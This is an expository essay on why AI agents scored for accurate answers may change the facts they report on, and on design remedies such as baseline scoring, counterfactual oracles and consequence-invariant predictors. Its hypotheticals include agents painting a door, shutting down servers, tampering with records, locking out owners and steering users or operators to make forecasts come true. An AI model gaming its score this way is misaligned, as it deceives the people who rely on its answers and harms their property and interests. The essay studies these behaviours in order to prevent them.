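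Hayes's doubt about separating sensing from acting also matters in practice. Dialling a combination tests whether it is right and, if it is, opens the safe. A designer who tried to protect questions by permitting only pure sensing actions would forbid dialling the combination, as well as pouring the liquid on the lawn. With a dated goal, the designer doesn't have to classify actions as sensing or acting.

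Asking the question this way requires the designer to specify when to sample the fact and when the answer is due. Golden calls information goals "inherently temporal" because asking for the value of a changeable fact makes no sense without both times. Golden's notation assumes that the user wants the present value as soon as possible.

### What a date leaves unprotected

When the question asks about a time before the agent's first action, the goal gives the agent no reason to change the target fact for the sake of its answer, whether the light is good or bad. The agent may still do whatever the inquiry needs, including opening gates, switching on lamps and breaking eggs. It may lack the information to answer, but the door's colour at noon is easier to establish than the colour the door would have had if the agent had left it alone. Somebody could have seen the door at noon, and an agent that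 looks before it paints can report the colour.

The drawback of this leniency is that the goal doesn't discourage damage to anything else. An agent may kill a lawn to find out whether the liquid in a bottle is poisonous. Petrick and Bacchus also let their agent drink the liquid, which poisons the agent if it would kill the grass. If the agent could check for symptoms, drinking the liquid would answer the question just as well, and so would serving it to a guest. The goal also doesn't protect the door once the agent has looked at it. An owner who wanted matching paint for a scratch could be told the correct noon colour, buy a tin of it and come home to find that the agent has since painted the door red.

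Golden offers two additions that would help. A "hands-off" goal forbids the agent from changing a stated fact. A tidiness goal, which combines "initially" with "satisfy", lets the agent change a fact as long as it restores the original value by the end. Both protect only what the designer thought to list. The designer would have to list the lawn separately, and a hands-off goal for the lawn would leave Petrick and Bacchus's agent with no test except drinking.

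A dated goal may even give the agent a new reason to interfere. It needs evidence of the door's colour at noon, so it gains by stopping other people from repainting the door until it has looked. An agent with enough power over its surroundings might lock the owner out. Similarly, when Golden's planner acts on an assumption that it intends to verify later, it keeps its own steps from changing the assumed fact until it has made the observation.

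An agent can also gain by altering records of the past if its answer is scored against them. Suppose the designer checks the agent's answer about the noon colour against the owner's register, and changing an entry carries a penalty of 0.05. The agent can write "red" in the register, answer "red" with certainty and end with a total penalty of 0.05, half of what it would expect from looking. This reduces its penalty by exactly as much as painting the door did earlier, but it is tampering with evidence rather than inverted fit. A planner that has to know the noon colour gains nothing by altering the register, because it would know that it had written the new entry itself.

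Other questions can't be tied to the time of asking without changing what they ask. A nurse who asks for a patient's temperature wants to know what it is when the answer arrives. The difference hardly matters if the agent replies within seconds. But if the nurse asks at noon and the agent takes all afternoon, the noon temperature will be out of date, and asking for the temperature at the time of the answer gives the agent all afternoon to influence it.

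Repeated questions cause trouble even when each has its own date. Suppose the owner asks for the door's colour on Monday morning and again on Tuesday morning, and the agent tries to minimise its total over both days. If it looks on Monday and gives the same credence on Tuesday, its expected total is 0.10 + 0.09 = 0.19. If it looks on Monday, answers and then paints the door, it can report Tuesday's colour with certainty, and its total is 0.10 + 0.05 = 0.15. Painting on Monday changes the answer to Tuesday's question, though not to Monday's.

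With a question about the future, the agent always has time to act before the fact is fixed. If the owner asks on Monday whether the door will be red on Friday, the agent can answer yes and then paint it red before Friday. A designer would need a baseline instead of a date, and the same difficulty affects experiments that have to produce the effect they measure.

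## Judging the belief apart from the act of adopting it

Adding a date to a question does little if the question is about the future or the answer has to be current when it arrives. Another remedy is to leave the question unchanged and have the designer judge a belief by how well it fits the facts, and separately judge the act of adopting it by its consequences.

Philosophers have worked this out most precisely in epistemic decision theory, which applies the mathematics of rational choice to credences. Many of them hold that only accuracy makes credences good in themselves, and that we should follow the rules of rational belief because doing so is a good way to be accurate. Their programme has its own version of the painted door, a case in which someone becomes more accurate overall by denying what she can plainly see.

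### A bribe for denying the obvious

Hilary Greaves described the Imps case in her 2013 article "Epistemic Decision Theory", and Konek and Levinstein treat it as the most troublesome one for the programme. Emily is walking through a garden and sees a child playing in front of her. Ten more children are in a summerhouse, and each may come out in a minute. They can read Emily's mind. If her credence that there is a child in front of her is x, each of the ten will come out with chance 1 − 0.5x. So each has an even chance of coming out if she is certain of the child she sees, and all ten will come out if she is certain that no child is there.

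Emily has eleven credences to form, one about each child, and her total loss is the sum of the eleven Brier losses.

- If she believes what she sees, her credence of 1 in the visible child costs her nothing. The best she can do for each of the others is a credence of 0.5, which costs 0.25 whether or not that child comes out. Her total is 10 × 0.25 = 2.5.
- If she denies what she sees, her credence of 0 in the visible child costs her 1. But she can now be certain that the other ten will come out, and they do, so her total is 1.

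A compromise doesn't help. If she has a credence of y in the visible child and matches her other credences to the resulting chances, her expected total is

(1 − y)² + 10(1 − y/2)(y/2) = 1 + 3y − 1.5y²,

which rises steadily from 1 at y = 0 to 2.5 at y = 1. Any doubt about the child in front of her lowers her loss, and complete denial lowers it most. The figures depend on the Brier loss, and some other measures of accuracy would make this particular denial unprofitable, but Konek and Levinstein accept that for any measure somebody could construct a case where denial pays.

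Greaves called the offer an epistemic bribe and argued that any plausible theory built on accuracy implies that Emily should accept it. Unlike the painter, who has to use a brush to change the facts, Emily changes what the children do just by having a certain credence. She also ends up with one false belief, while the painter has none. But in both cases, someone gets a higher accuracy score by making the facts easier to be right about.

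### Two kinds of value

Konek and Levinstein reply that the puzzle conflates two evaluations. They read Anscombe's story as an account of what makes an action or a belief good. The shopper's action is good to the extent that it causes the world to satisfy his desires, and the detective's belief is good to the extent that it is close to the truth. They then give each kind of value its own formula.

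The value of an act A in a possible world w is

V_A(w) = [c(w‖A)/c(w)] · u(w).

A possible world is a complete way things might be. The agent's present credence that w is the actual world is c(w), and u(w) is how desirable the agent finds w. The double bar stands for a subjunctive supposition, so c(w‖A) is the agent's credence that w would be actual if the agent were to do A. An ordinary conditional credence, written with a single bar, can have a different value. If Oswald didn't kill Kennedy, somebody else did, so your credence that somebody else killed him, conditional on Oswald not having done it, is close to 1. But you may think that if Oswald hadn't killed him, nobody would have, and then your subjunctive credence that somebody else would have killed him is close to 0.

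The fraction measures how much the act helps to make w actual. It is above 1 if the act promotes w and below 1 if the act hinders it. If an agent thinks a door is equally likely to be red or blue, painting it red has a fraction of 1/0.5 = 2 for the possibility that the door is red and 0 for the possibility that it is blue. To compare acts, the agent averages V_A(w) over all worlds, weighting each by c(w). The two occurrences of c(w) cancel, leaving the sum of c(w‖A)u(w). This is the rule of causal decision theory, which ranks acts by the results they would cause.

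The value of a credal state, meaning a complete set of credences c, is simply

V_c(w) = −I(c, w),

where I(c, w) is the inaccuracy of those credences in w, such as their summed Brier loss. This formula has no fraction, because a belief gets no credit for helping to make itself true. To compare its own state with some other state p, an agent normally averages I(p, w) over the worlds, weighting each by its present credence c(w). It doesn't first suppose that it has adopted p.

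The two rules give different results for Emily's bribe. Suppose she currently believes what she sees and has a credence of 0.5 about each of the other children.

| Credences | Loss that adopting them would bring | Loss Emily expects of them, given her present credences |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in the visible child, 0.5 in each of the others | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| 0 in the visible child, 1 in each of the others | 1 | 6 |

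Taking the bribe is the better act, but the credences Emily would adopt are much worse when judged as a state. They are wrong about the visible child, which gives a penalty of 1. They also assign certainty to all ten children coming out, when Emily expects about half of them to stay indoors, which adds an expected penalty of 10 × 0.5 = 5.

Konek and Levinstein hold that epistemic rationality concerns only how we evaluate credal states, not the act of adopting them, because only the states have the mind-to-world direction of fit. On their account, a person is epistemically irrational if she prefers some other credal state to her own, or ought to prefer it given her evidence. They grant that Emily, if she cares only about accuracy, has good practical reason to take the bribe, but she can't both take it and be in the state that the evidence favours. They find this no stranger than the case of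 someone whose evidence shows that a partner is cheating but who would be better off believing otherwise.

### Credences that approve of themselves

A weakness of averaging over present credences appears once Emily has taken the bribe. She is now certain that no child is in front of her and that the other ten will come out. If she uses those credences to rate her own state, she expects a loss of 0 and has no reason to prefer any other state.

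Konek and Levinstein therefore add a principle called Deference to Chance. Roughly, if someone knows the objective chances and her credences have departed from them, her estimates of accuracy should follow the chances. Emily has conclusive evidence that there is a child in front of her, so she should assign a loss of 1 to her own state and a loss of 0 to a state that is certain of all eleven children. She ought to prefer that state even though she can't reach it, since becoming certain of the visible child would lower the others' chances of coming out to a half. Konek and Levinstein offer the principle for cases like this one, and accept that it would give the wrong answer if somebody rewarded Emily for false credences about the chances themselves.

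Someone can expect her mistaken credences to be more accurate than the correct ones, even when her credences don't affect the facts. Blackwell and Drucker (2017), in *When Propriety Is Improper*, consider a person who means to update her credences in one way, slips, and then notices the slip. It seems rational for her to switch to the credences she should have had. But under a strictly proper scoring rule, anyone whose credences obey the laws of probability expects every other set of credences to do worse, so she would expect the correction to make her credences less accurate. For example, suppose a camera's readings support a credence of 0.9 that a door is red, but a fault causes a machine to store 0.6. If the machine uses the stored 0.6 to calculate expected Brier loss, the loss is 0.24 for keeping the entry and 0.6 × 0.01 + 0.4 × 0.81 = 0.33 for changing it to 0.9, so a machine that minimized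 expected loss would keep the faulty entry.

The person could treat her discovery of the slip as new evidence and update again. Blackwell and Drucker answer that this works only if she had already settled what to believe on discovering such a slip, and they see no reason why rationality should require people to foresee every mistake they might make. Konek and Levinstein have a partial answer, since they define irrationality by what a person ought to prefer given her evidence. But this answer relies on the evidence rather than the score to identify the mistake. In practice, a machine should keep its camera readings and recompute the credence from them when something looks wrong.

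Blackwell and Drucker mainly challenge the assumption that only proper scoring rules may be used to judge credences. Konek and Levinstein rely on this assumption to show that Emily's evidence-respecting state comes out best. Suppose someone cares about the plain distance between her credence and the truth. If her credence is 0.9, she expects a loss of 0.18 from keeping it (0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.9) and only 0.1 from becoming certain. By her own standard, she should become certain even though her evidence doesn't support certainty. Blackwell and Drucker allow that there may be rational limits on how people value accuracy, but find that the usual arguments don't show that everyone must value it according to a proper scoring rule.

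Blackwell and Drucker would deal with bribes by separating epistemic decision theory from epistemology, much as philosophers separate decision theory from ethics. We can use decision theory to work out what a serial killer should do to get what he wants without approving of it. In their example, Clara is an atheist scientist who can get a research grant only if she sincerely becomes a Christian. She thinks the evidence is strongly against Christianity, but the research would give her many other true beliefs. On their view, converting would get Clara more of what she wants epistemically, but it can still be wrong by the standards of epistemology.

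This keeps Konek and Levinstein's verdict on Emily, but on different grounds. It also makes the dispute about scoring rules less pressing for machines. A theorist may have no right to replace a person's own way of valuing accuracy, but a machine's designer chooses how it is scored and can choose the Brier loss.

### Whether the rule still aims at accuracy

Emily knows that if she took the bribe, her loss would be 1, so it is hard to say what the 6 in the table measures. Carr, in *Epistemic Utility Theory and the Aim of Belief*, raises this problem for every rule of the kind that Konek and Levinstein use. The 6 comes from comparing the bribed credences with worlds in which Emily hasn't taken the bribe and some of the children stay indoors, where nobody has those credences. One can compare a list of numbers with the facts in those worlds, but in Carr's view the result is a property of a mathematical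 object and can't be the accuracy of anybody's beliefs. It also can't be an expected accuracy in the usual sense, because the expected value of a quantity that someone knows for certain should equal the known value.

Carr prefers rules that ignore a belief's effects, since she thinks rational belief follows the evidence, and she doesn't conclude that Emily should take the bribe. She objects to how philosophers have justified these rules. They say that belief aims at accuracy, but the rules sometimes recommend credences that a person can be sure are less accurate than others she might have had.

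Konek and Levinstein answer with an analogy. You could ensure that your partner's birthday present matches her desires by buying socks and giving her a pill that makes her want them. The pill would change her desires, as the brush changes the door. Or you could pay attention to her and buy what she already seems to want. This will probably produce a worse match on average, but it is a good way to fit the present to her desires. They think the rules of rational belief are likewise a good means to accuracy "in the right way", by fitting credences to the world.

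Konek and Levinstein reason that a credence isn't valuable because of what it causes, so the rules for pursuing valuable credences should ignore what it causes. Marxen, in *Epistemic Utility Theory's Difficult Future*, doubts that this follows. He compares it with a car trader choosing between a new car and a used one with the same market value. The new car will lose value as soon as the trader buys it. A car's worth to the trader is its market value, whatever caused that value, but the trader would be foolish to ignore how buying the car changes it.

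The analogies differ because the trader wants value however it arises, while the giver of the present cares how the match arises. If Emily only wants accurate credences, Marxen is right that she has no reason to ignore her influence on the children. If she wants to be accurate by conforming to the facts, ignoring it makes sense, but then the direction of fit is already part of her aim and hasn't been derived from the value of accuracy. A designer can accept this, but has to specify the direction of fit as well as the score.

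Richard Pettigrew, by contrast, accepts that Emily should take the bribe. According to Marxen, Pettigrew holds that we think otherwise because we rely on the shortcut of checking whether a person's credences fit her evidence. This is easier than calculating expected accuracy and almost always gives the same answer, except in bizarre cases where credences affect their own accuracy. The defence may work for people, but it does little to help someone designing a machine with a paintbrush. The machine will often be able to influence what it has been asked about, and the designer wants it to stick to the evidence in exactly those cases.

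In 2013 Michael Caie argued that counting the effects of beliefs can require incoherent credences. In Carr's version of the argument, you will manage a handstand exactly when your credence that you will is 0.5 or less. A credence of 0.5 in success and 0 in failure then has a total Brier loss of 0.25, whereas the best pair that adds up to 1 has a loss of 0.5. Caie took this as a reason to permit incoherence, while Carr takes it as a reason not to count the effects. In a similar case, Konek and Levinstein conclude that every credence is irrational, and they attribute this to the harshness of the situation rather than to a fault in their theory.

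Caie, in *A Problem for Credal Consequentialism*, later found a more general difficulty with judging credences by their expected results. An agent doing this needs opinions about how accurate it would be if it adopted each credence open to it, and in very many cases it lacks them. Caie argues that if the expected result is undefined for infinitely many options, there is no principled way to permit some and forbid others. Either all are permissible, or none are, or the question doesn't apply. He exempts Konek and Levinstein's theory, which he describes as non-consequentialist, although they call it consequentialist because accuracy determines which states are right. An agent does need less to apply their rule for states. It needs credences about the children but, except in cases that call for Deference to Chance, no forecast of what each possible credence would make the children do.

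Carr also objects to the philosopher James Joyce's version of the separation between acts and states. Suppose a reliable yoga teacher tells you that your chance of managing a handstand will equal your credence that you will manage it. Becoming certain, either way, would guarantee perfect accuracy. In Emily's case, defenders of the separation can recommend the act and criticise the state it leads to, but here the resulting state has nothing wrong with it. If certainty is a mistake, the mistake is moving to it from an even credence without any evidence. Konek and Levinstein discuss a similar case, in which a man is about to leap across a chasm, and accept every credence he might have about his success. They say epistemic rationality tells you where to be, "not what to do", so their rule applies only to where the person ends up and gives no grounds for criticising the move.

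### What a designer gets from the rule

Under the rule for states, a designer should make the part of a system that sets its credences respond to evidence and ignore the effects of holding a credence. If the objective also rewards the machine for holding a credence high, accuracy takes priority over that reward. A machine that followed this rule would turn down Emily's bribe.

The designer would need to build this in, because training on results could remove it. Suppose a machine faced Emily's situation thousands of times and a training process adjusted it to lower its average Brier loss. The average loss would be 2.5 for believing in the visible child and 1 for denying it, so training would lead the machine to deny it. Scoring each credence in the world it helped to produce amounts to applying the rule for acts, even if the designer thinks the score measures how good the beliefs are.

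Konek and Levinstein don't discuss a machine that inquires on somebody else's behalf, and neither do their critics, so applying the two rules to the painted door is an extension of their work. The rule for states doesn't cover the choice between looking at the door and painting it, because both are acts.

It also gives no grounds for faulting the painter afterwards. Konek and Levinstein give the example of a God who believes that there is light when there isn't. The belief has no epistemic value at that point, even if it causes there to be light. Once there is light, the belief is accurate and has its full value. The same is true of the painter's belief. Before the agent paints, "the door is red" may be false, and the agent's plan to make it true adds nothing to the belief's epistemic value. Afterwards the door is red, and certainty that it is red is as accurate as a credence can be.

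In the earlier example of the red or blue door, an agent following the rule should have a credence of 0.5 that the door is red if it does nothing, 0.9 if it looks and the camera shows red, and 1 if it paints the door red. The rule is good advice in every case, but only about what to believe after the agent has acted.

Konek and Levinstein do suggest a way for their theory to guide action. They say we can call an epistemic act rational, in a loose sense, if it leads to a state that the agent wouldn't want to exchange for another. Guessing, looking and painting all pass that test, since each can end in the credence that best fits what the agent then knows.

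Konek and Levinstein also describe a variant of Imps in which Emily can reach the same credences by either of two mental processes. If she uses the first, the children respond to her credence as before. If she uses the second, each child has an even chance of coming out whatever she believes. Taking the bribe by the first process brings a loss of 1, and by the second an expected loss of 6. They use this to argue that the act of adopting a credence is too coarse to evaluate, because its results depend on how the person does it. Similarly, an agent can come to believe that a door is red by looking at a red door or by painting a blue one red, and the difference matters to the person who asked.

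The rule for acts distinguishes the two routes but ranks the wrong one higher, because painting the red or blue door gave a lower total than looking at it. Konek and Levinstein see no reason to limit this rule to mental acts. They point out that one could equally use it to assess how much accuracy you would gain by building the Large Hadron Collider or reading your sister's diary, and they class all such assessments as practical. That seems right, and it leaves the choice of inquiry to practical reasoning, where the agent still has its original incentive to paint.

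A designer could try applying the rule for states to the choice of inquiry, by rating the agent's final answer from the credences it had before it acted. Those credences give the door an even chance of being red. If the agent paints the door and answers "red" with certainty, the expected loss is 0.5, and the penalty of 0.05 for painting brings the total to 0.55. The total for looking is still 0.10, so the agent looks. This rating has the feature that Carr found puzzling, since 0.5 isn't the loss the answer would actually have after painting. Here the feature is useful, because the agent gains nothing by changing the door. But the rating can't ignore every effect of the agent's actions. If the agent has to switch on a lamp before the camera can see anything, the rating must include the lamp's effect on the picture while still excluding the effect of painting on the door.

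## Removing the reward for influencing the fact

An agent asked to report a door's colour can improve its answer by switching on a lamp or by painting the door, but its designer should reward it only for switching on the lamp. To do that, the designer has to separate the different ways an action can improve the agent's score. A diagram of causes and effects shows what they are.

### Two routes from an act to a score

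Suppose someone asks an agent at eleven o'clock whether a server will be up at noon. The agent can read the server's log and can also shut the server down. Before noon, it has to state its credence that the server will be up.

An agent's action can raise its score by two routes. The first is the route of information, in which the action affects what the agent learns and therefore what it reports. Reading the log helps the agent this way. The second is the route of influence, in which the action changes the target fact. Shutting the server down helps the agent this way, because the designer scores the report by comparing it with the fact.

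*Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) calls a drawing of this kind a causal influence diagram. It has a node for the agent's decision, one or more nodes for what the agent is trying to maximise, and further nodes for everything else that matters. Arrows stand for causal influence, except that an arrow into a decision marks something the agent knows when it decides. The theory covers a single decision, but that decision can be the choice of a whole plan, including what the agent will report after each possible observation.

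Everitt and colleagues use such diagrams to define three properties that a variable can have:

- It has value of information if the agent could get a better score by seeing it before deciding.
- It has value of control if the agent could get a better score by choosing how it is set.
- There is an instrumental control incentive on it (here, a control incentive) if the agent can gain by influencing it through the decision it actually has.

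Only variables that the decision doesn't affect can have value of information, since nobody can see the result of a decision before making it. The server's state at noon can't have value of information because the agent may change that state, though the condition of the server's disk at eleven can. A variable can have value of control even if the agent can't influence it. A weather forecaster scored by Brier loss would do better if they could choose the weather, so the weather has value of control. But the forecaster has no control incentive, because nothing they do affects the weather.

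The exact definition of a control incentive compares two scores for an agent that follows an optimal plan. One is the ordinary score U. The other, which Everitt and colleagues write as U with the subscript X_d, is the score the agent would get if only the variable X took the value it would have had under some other decision d. There is a control incentive on X if, for every optimal plan, the expected values of these scores differ, given what the agent knows.

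They also prove that the diagram alone shows whether a control incentive is possible. A diagram admits a control incentive on X exactly when a path of arrows leads from the decision through X to the score. Without such a path, no choice of numbers can produce the incentive. If there is a path, some choice of numbers does, though the actual numbers may not, and the diagram doesn't show how strong the incentive is. The test for value of control is looser because the path can start at X, but it is applied after deleting the arrows for observations that the agent has no use for.

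### Scoring against what would have happened

Suppose the server has a 0.8 chance of being up at noon if the agent leaves it alone, and shutting it down carries a penalty of 0.02. If the agent leaves it alone, its best report is 0.8, which gives an expected Brier loss of 0.8 × 0.04 + 0.2 × 0.64 = 0.16. If it shuts the server down, it can correctly report 0 and its total loss is only the 0.02 penalty, so it shuts the server down.

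This is a control incentive by the definition above. The optimal plan is to shut the server down and report 0, which gives an expected total of 0.02. If only the server's state reverted to what it would have been without the shutdown, the agent would still report 0, but the server would probably be up, and the expected total would be 0.8 + 0.02 = 0.82.

The designer can remove the incentive by scoring the report against a baseline, which here is whether the server would have been up at noon if the agent had left it alone. Shutting the server down then doesn't change what the report is scored against. The best report is 0.8 either way, and the totals are 0.16 for leaving the server alone and 0.18 for shutting it down.

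The agent can still reduce its expected loss by gathering information. Suppose reading the log carries a penalty of 0.01 and shows whether the disk is failing. A quarter of such disks are failing. A server with a failing disk has a 0.2 chance of lasting until noon, while one with a healthy disk is certain to last. The table gives the expected loss plus penalties for four plans.

| Plan | Scored on the actual state at noon | Scored on the state if left alone |
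|---|---|---|
| Leave the server alone | 0.16 | 0.16 |
| Shut it down | 0.02 | 0.18 |
| Read the log and leave the server alone | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Read the log and shut the server down if the disk is failing | 0.015 | 0.055 |

Under ordinary scoring, the agent's best plan is to read the log and then shut the server down only if the log leaves it unsure, which is when the owner most needs an honest forecast. Under baseline scoring, its best plan is to read the log and leave the server alone.

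Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022) give the general version in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*. They divide the state of the world into a part that the agent may use as a means to its ends and a "delicate" part, Z, that it may not. The designer picks a default action ā and works out how Z would have developed under it. Each available action a earns the score it would get if Z had developed that way, so the agent is rewarded for the effects of a that don't pass through Z.

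"Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives" calls a part of the world delicate if it is hard to specify a reward for it and easy to do harm by deliberately changing it. Its main example is a person's preferences, which an article recommender could make more predictable. A fact that a machine is asked to find out fits this description fairly well, because someone who only wants to know whether a server will be up may have no preferred outcome to reward.

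A question about how things stood when it was asked is a special case, because the fact is settled before the agent acts. The agent's action cannot affect the fact, so the baseline value is the actual value and nobody has to estimate it. If the question is about the future, the action can affect the fact, and the designer has to replace the fact in the score with its baseline value.

Replacing the fact with its baseline value in the score alone may not be enough if the agent can observe the fact after acting. Suppose an agent has to report a door's noon colour and hasn't looked yet. The door's present colour is evidence of its noon colour, so a path leads from the agent's action through the present colour to the camera, the report and the score. Because of that path, the agent gains by locking out an owner who wants to repaint. Farquhar and colleagues remove this path too, by using the fact's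 baseline value everywhere in the calculation, including in what the agent would see. A designer can do this in a simulation, but a real camera can only show the door's actual colour.

### What agents did under baseline scoring

Farquhar and colleagues tried their method in two simulations. In one, an agent is rewarded for reaching an ice cream before it melts. The long way round earns 1 and the short way earns 10, but a person is standing on the short way, and the agent can push them into a river. An agent with the ordinary objective pushes the person in and takes the short way. Their method instead calculates rewards as if the person stayed where they were. The short way is blocked in that calculation, so the agent goes the long way. When the researchers made this agent act at random one time in ten, it still didn't push the person in deliberately, but it sometimes did so by accident and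 then took the short way.

The recommender simulation is closer to a question, because the system has to predict which topic each user will like. It had ten types of user and ten types of article. Users became more interested in whatever the system showed them, so the system could make its predictions come true by changing the users. Over 2,000 steps and 100 repetitions, three versions of baseline scoring all slowed the drift in users' preferences but didn't stop it, and their accuracy was about the same as that of ordinary scoring. Even random recommendations caused some drift, and accurate ones caused more because they kept showing users the same topics.

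### Answers that nobody reads

An agent with no access to a server's controls may still influence the server through its answer. Suppose the operators shut down any server that the agent says is about to fail. If the agent forecasts a probability of 0 that the server will stay up, the operators shut it down, so the forecast comes true and has no loss. An honest forecast of 0.8 would have an expected loss of 0.16 if the operators ignored it.

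Stuart Armstrong and Xavier O'Rorke proposed a remedy in *Good and safe uses of AI Oracles* (2017). An oracle here is an AI system that only answers questions. Switching it off before anyone saw its answer would remove any reason to manipulate people, but the answer would be useless. With their "counterfactual oracle", people usually read the answer, but with a small probability the system hides it from them and passes it to an automatic judge. The oracle gets a score only when the answer is hidden. The reward is R′ = I_E × R, where R is the ordinary score and I_E is 1 if the answer stays hidden and 0 otherwise.

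Since its score depends only on the hidden occasions, the oracle does best to answer as if nobody will read what it says. In the server example, the expected loss on those occasions is 0.8 for a forecast of 0 and 0.16 for a forecast of 0.8, so the oracle reports 0.8. *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (2019) draws this as two copies of the world, one in which people read the answer and one in which they don't. Only the second copy has an arrow to the score, so the incentive to influence the actual world disappears.

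This is baseline scoring with silence as the default action. Its great advantage is that the baseline sometimes actually happens, so the judge can observe it. The drawback is that most answers go unscored. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) describes a variant in which answers are hidden only in the model that the system plans with. People can then read every answer, but the designer must again trust a model of what would happen if they couldn't.

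A forecast of what would happen if nobody read it is useful as a warning. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* points out that people who ask about future risks want predictions that turn out false because somebody acted on them. The forecast is less useful to someone who wants to know what will happen once they have read it. This difficulty is inherent in questions whose answer depends on the agent.

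Hiding the answer also doesn't stop the oracle from influencing the fact by other means. If the oracle can shut the server down, it can make a forecast of 0 correct even when nobody reads the forecast. The designer would have to disconnect the switch on the scored occasions and leave the log readable, without letting the oracle know which occasions those were.

### Learning that the learner cannot steer

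Some agents have to find out what people want and then do it. Finding out is a belief-like goal whose target fact is what people want, and the agent may be able to influence that fact or what it hears about it. If one instruction would be easier for the agent to satisfy than another, it has a reason to steer the person towards the easier one.

*Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (2020), by Armstrong, Jan Leike and colleagues, sets out two conditions for preventing this. A learning process is unriggable, roughly, if the agent's choices can't change what it will learn on average. The stronger condition is that the process is uninfluenceable, meaning that what the agent learns depends entirely on background facts about its environment. If the process is riggable, the agent may even choose a course that is worse by every standard it might end up learning, because that course pushes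 the learning in the direction the agent prefers.

The weaker condition, unriggability, still lets an agent change individual answers. Suppose doors are equally likely to be red or blue, and an agent repaints each one the other colour before looking. Half the doors still turn out red, so the average answer is unchanged, but every individual answer is reversed. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* also notes that an agent could completely invert an unriggable process. An uninfluenceable process would tie the answer to the colour each door had before the agent arrived.

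The designer has to do a lot in advance to meet this condition. A learning process that people can modify while it runs is almost certainly riggable, because the agent can influence those people. If the process consists of asking a parent, the designer has to define "asking" and "parent" well enough that nothing else will count, which is harder than recording the colour of a door.

### A predictor with no stake in the outcome

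The methods so far change what an agent's answer is compared with. Yoshua Bengio and colleagues instead propose a system that never receives feedback about the effects of its answers. According to LawZero's *Research* list, their 2025 paper argued that AI agents trained by current methods could lead to an irreversible loss of human control, and proposed a safer alternative, a "Scientist AI". LawZero, the organisation now building it, makes a distinction close to the one between the two directions of fit. It says that a scientist tries to understand and predict the world accurately, whereas an agent tries to change it to get what it wants.

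The design centres on a Predictor, which takes a statement such as "It will rain in Montreal on 1 January 2030" and returns a probability. Its training data separate facts from claims. Measurements, proofs and program outputs count as facts. Everything else is recorded as something a particular source said, so the Predictor has to infer whether it was true. Its probabilities are meant to match the Bayesian posterior, the probabilities that follow from a prior and a fixed body of data.

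*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) requires training to be "consequence-invariant", meaning that no part of it may reward or select a Predictor because of what happens when people use its answers. LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* gives the example of a footballer who plays for Brazil, predicts that Brazil will lose, and throws the match. Training that rewarded correct forecasts of the player's own matches would encourage this, but training that used only matches already played would not. Consequence invariance also forbids developers from choosing between versions of the Predictor by checking which one's published forecasts came true.

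The Predictor must still be able to forecast the effects of its own answers, so during training it gets questions of the form "What would the probability of Y be if the answer given here were q?", for various values of q. *The Scientist AI* (Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues) traces this idea to the work on oracles and says that evaluating such counterfactuals accurately is an open problem.

Bengio and colleagues prove that the ideal they aim for, the posterior, is itself consequence-invariant. If we relabel future outcomes without changing the past or any prior probabilities, the posterior gives the relabelled questions the same answers as the originals, because its data lie in the past. In one of their examples, a number moves up or down by 1 at each step, and the Predictor's forecasts affect the direction. An invariant Predictor has to balance any upward push at one position with an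 equal downward push at the mirror-image position across zero, so it can't drive the number towards +5 from both sides. It could still drive the number towards 0, because 0 is its own mirror image.

They also prove a bound for Predictors that fall short of the ideal. At every stage of training,

probability of a dangerous Predictor ≤ C × R.

A Predictor is dangerous if using it, even behind a safety check, would raise the odds of some specified harm by more than a set amount. R is the largest share of dangerous Predictors at any one level of training loss before training starts, and C limits how far training can increase that share. The proof takes only a few lines once one assumes that C exists, so the result depends mainly on the argument that C and R are small. Bengio and colleagues argue that a serious harm would require many coordinated errors, which a random Predictor would almost never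 make and which training does not encourage. They accept that neither C nor R can be calculated directly in practice, and that experiments could refute the claim that R is small but could not establish it.

The bound does not rule out inverted fit, because it covers harms that take many coordinated errors, and a forecast can make itself true in one step.

Nobody has yet reported a test of a complete Scientist AI. Bengio and colleagues specify what sorting facts from claims has to achieve, but don't give a finished procedure. Fornasiere and colleagues describe the work as under way, with evaluations of each component at increasing scale. *Latent Coherence* (2026) examines whether frontier language models already have one property that the training aims for. It compares the probability a model gives directly with the average it gets by working through the possible values of a hidden cause.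 This kind of consistency is desirable, but it doesn't show whether an agent influenced the answer, since an agent that shuts a server down and then reports 0 can be perfectly consistent.

Fornasiere and colleagues say that the Predictor also performs no experiments and has no goal of understanding more than it can deduce from past data. If those data don't include the server's log, it can only report its uncertainty, and another program has to decide whether to read the log. *AI Safety* (2026) describes such an arrangement, in which an agent proposes to install a software patch, the Predictor forecasts what would happen, and a separate layer compares the forecast with fixed safety thresholds. If the designer scored that agent on the accuracy of its final answers, it would have the original incentive to shut the server down. The Predictor's forecasts would prevent the shutdown only if the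 designer had listed it among the harms.

### Where the baseline comes from

Once an agent has shut the server down, nobody can observe whether it would have lasted until noon. Farquhar and colleagues suggest three substitutes for that observation. The designer can simulate what would have happened under a policy they trust, apply a rule for how the fact usually develops, or hold the fact at its starting value. The third option is simple but works badly for the server, because if the server is up at eleven, the score counts it as up at noon. The agent can then answer "up" with certainty, and the owner learns nothing about the one-in-five chance that it will fail. Farquhar and colleagues also acknowledge that when effects unfold over more than one step, experiments alone can't determine the quantity they want the agent to maximise. That requires further assumptions, which are easiest to justify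 in a simulation.

Scoring the agent against the actual outcome when it has left the server alone, and against an estimate only when it hasn't, can bring back the control incentive. A designer might choose this rule because an agent that gains nothing by shutting the server down will normally leave it alone, and then the server's actual state at noon is the baseline. But the rule lets the agent's action determine which standard applies. Suppose the estimate treats a server that is up at eleven as certain to stay up. The agent can then shut the server down and answer "up" for a total penalty of 0.02, compared with 0.16 for leaving it alone.

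Farquhar and colleagues avoid this by requiring that the baseline not depend on anything the action affects. If the designer uses the same estimate in every case, an error in that estimate makes the answers less accurate but gives the agent no reason to interfere. Suppose the designer's model puts the server's chance at 0.6 instead of 0.8. The agent does best to report 0.6, which is wrong, but it expects a total of 0.24 if it leaves the server alone and 0.26 if it shuts the server down.

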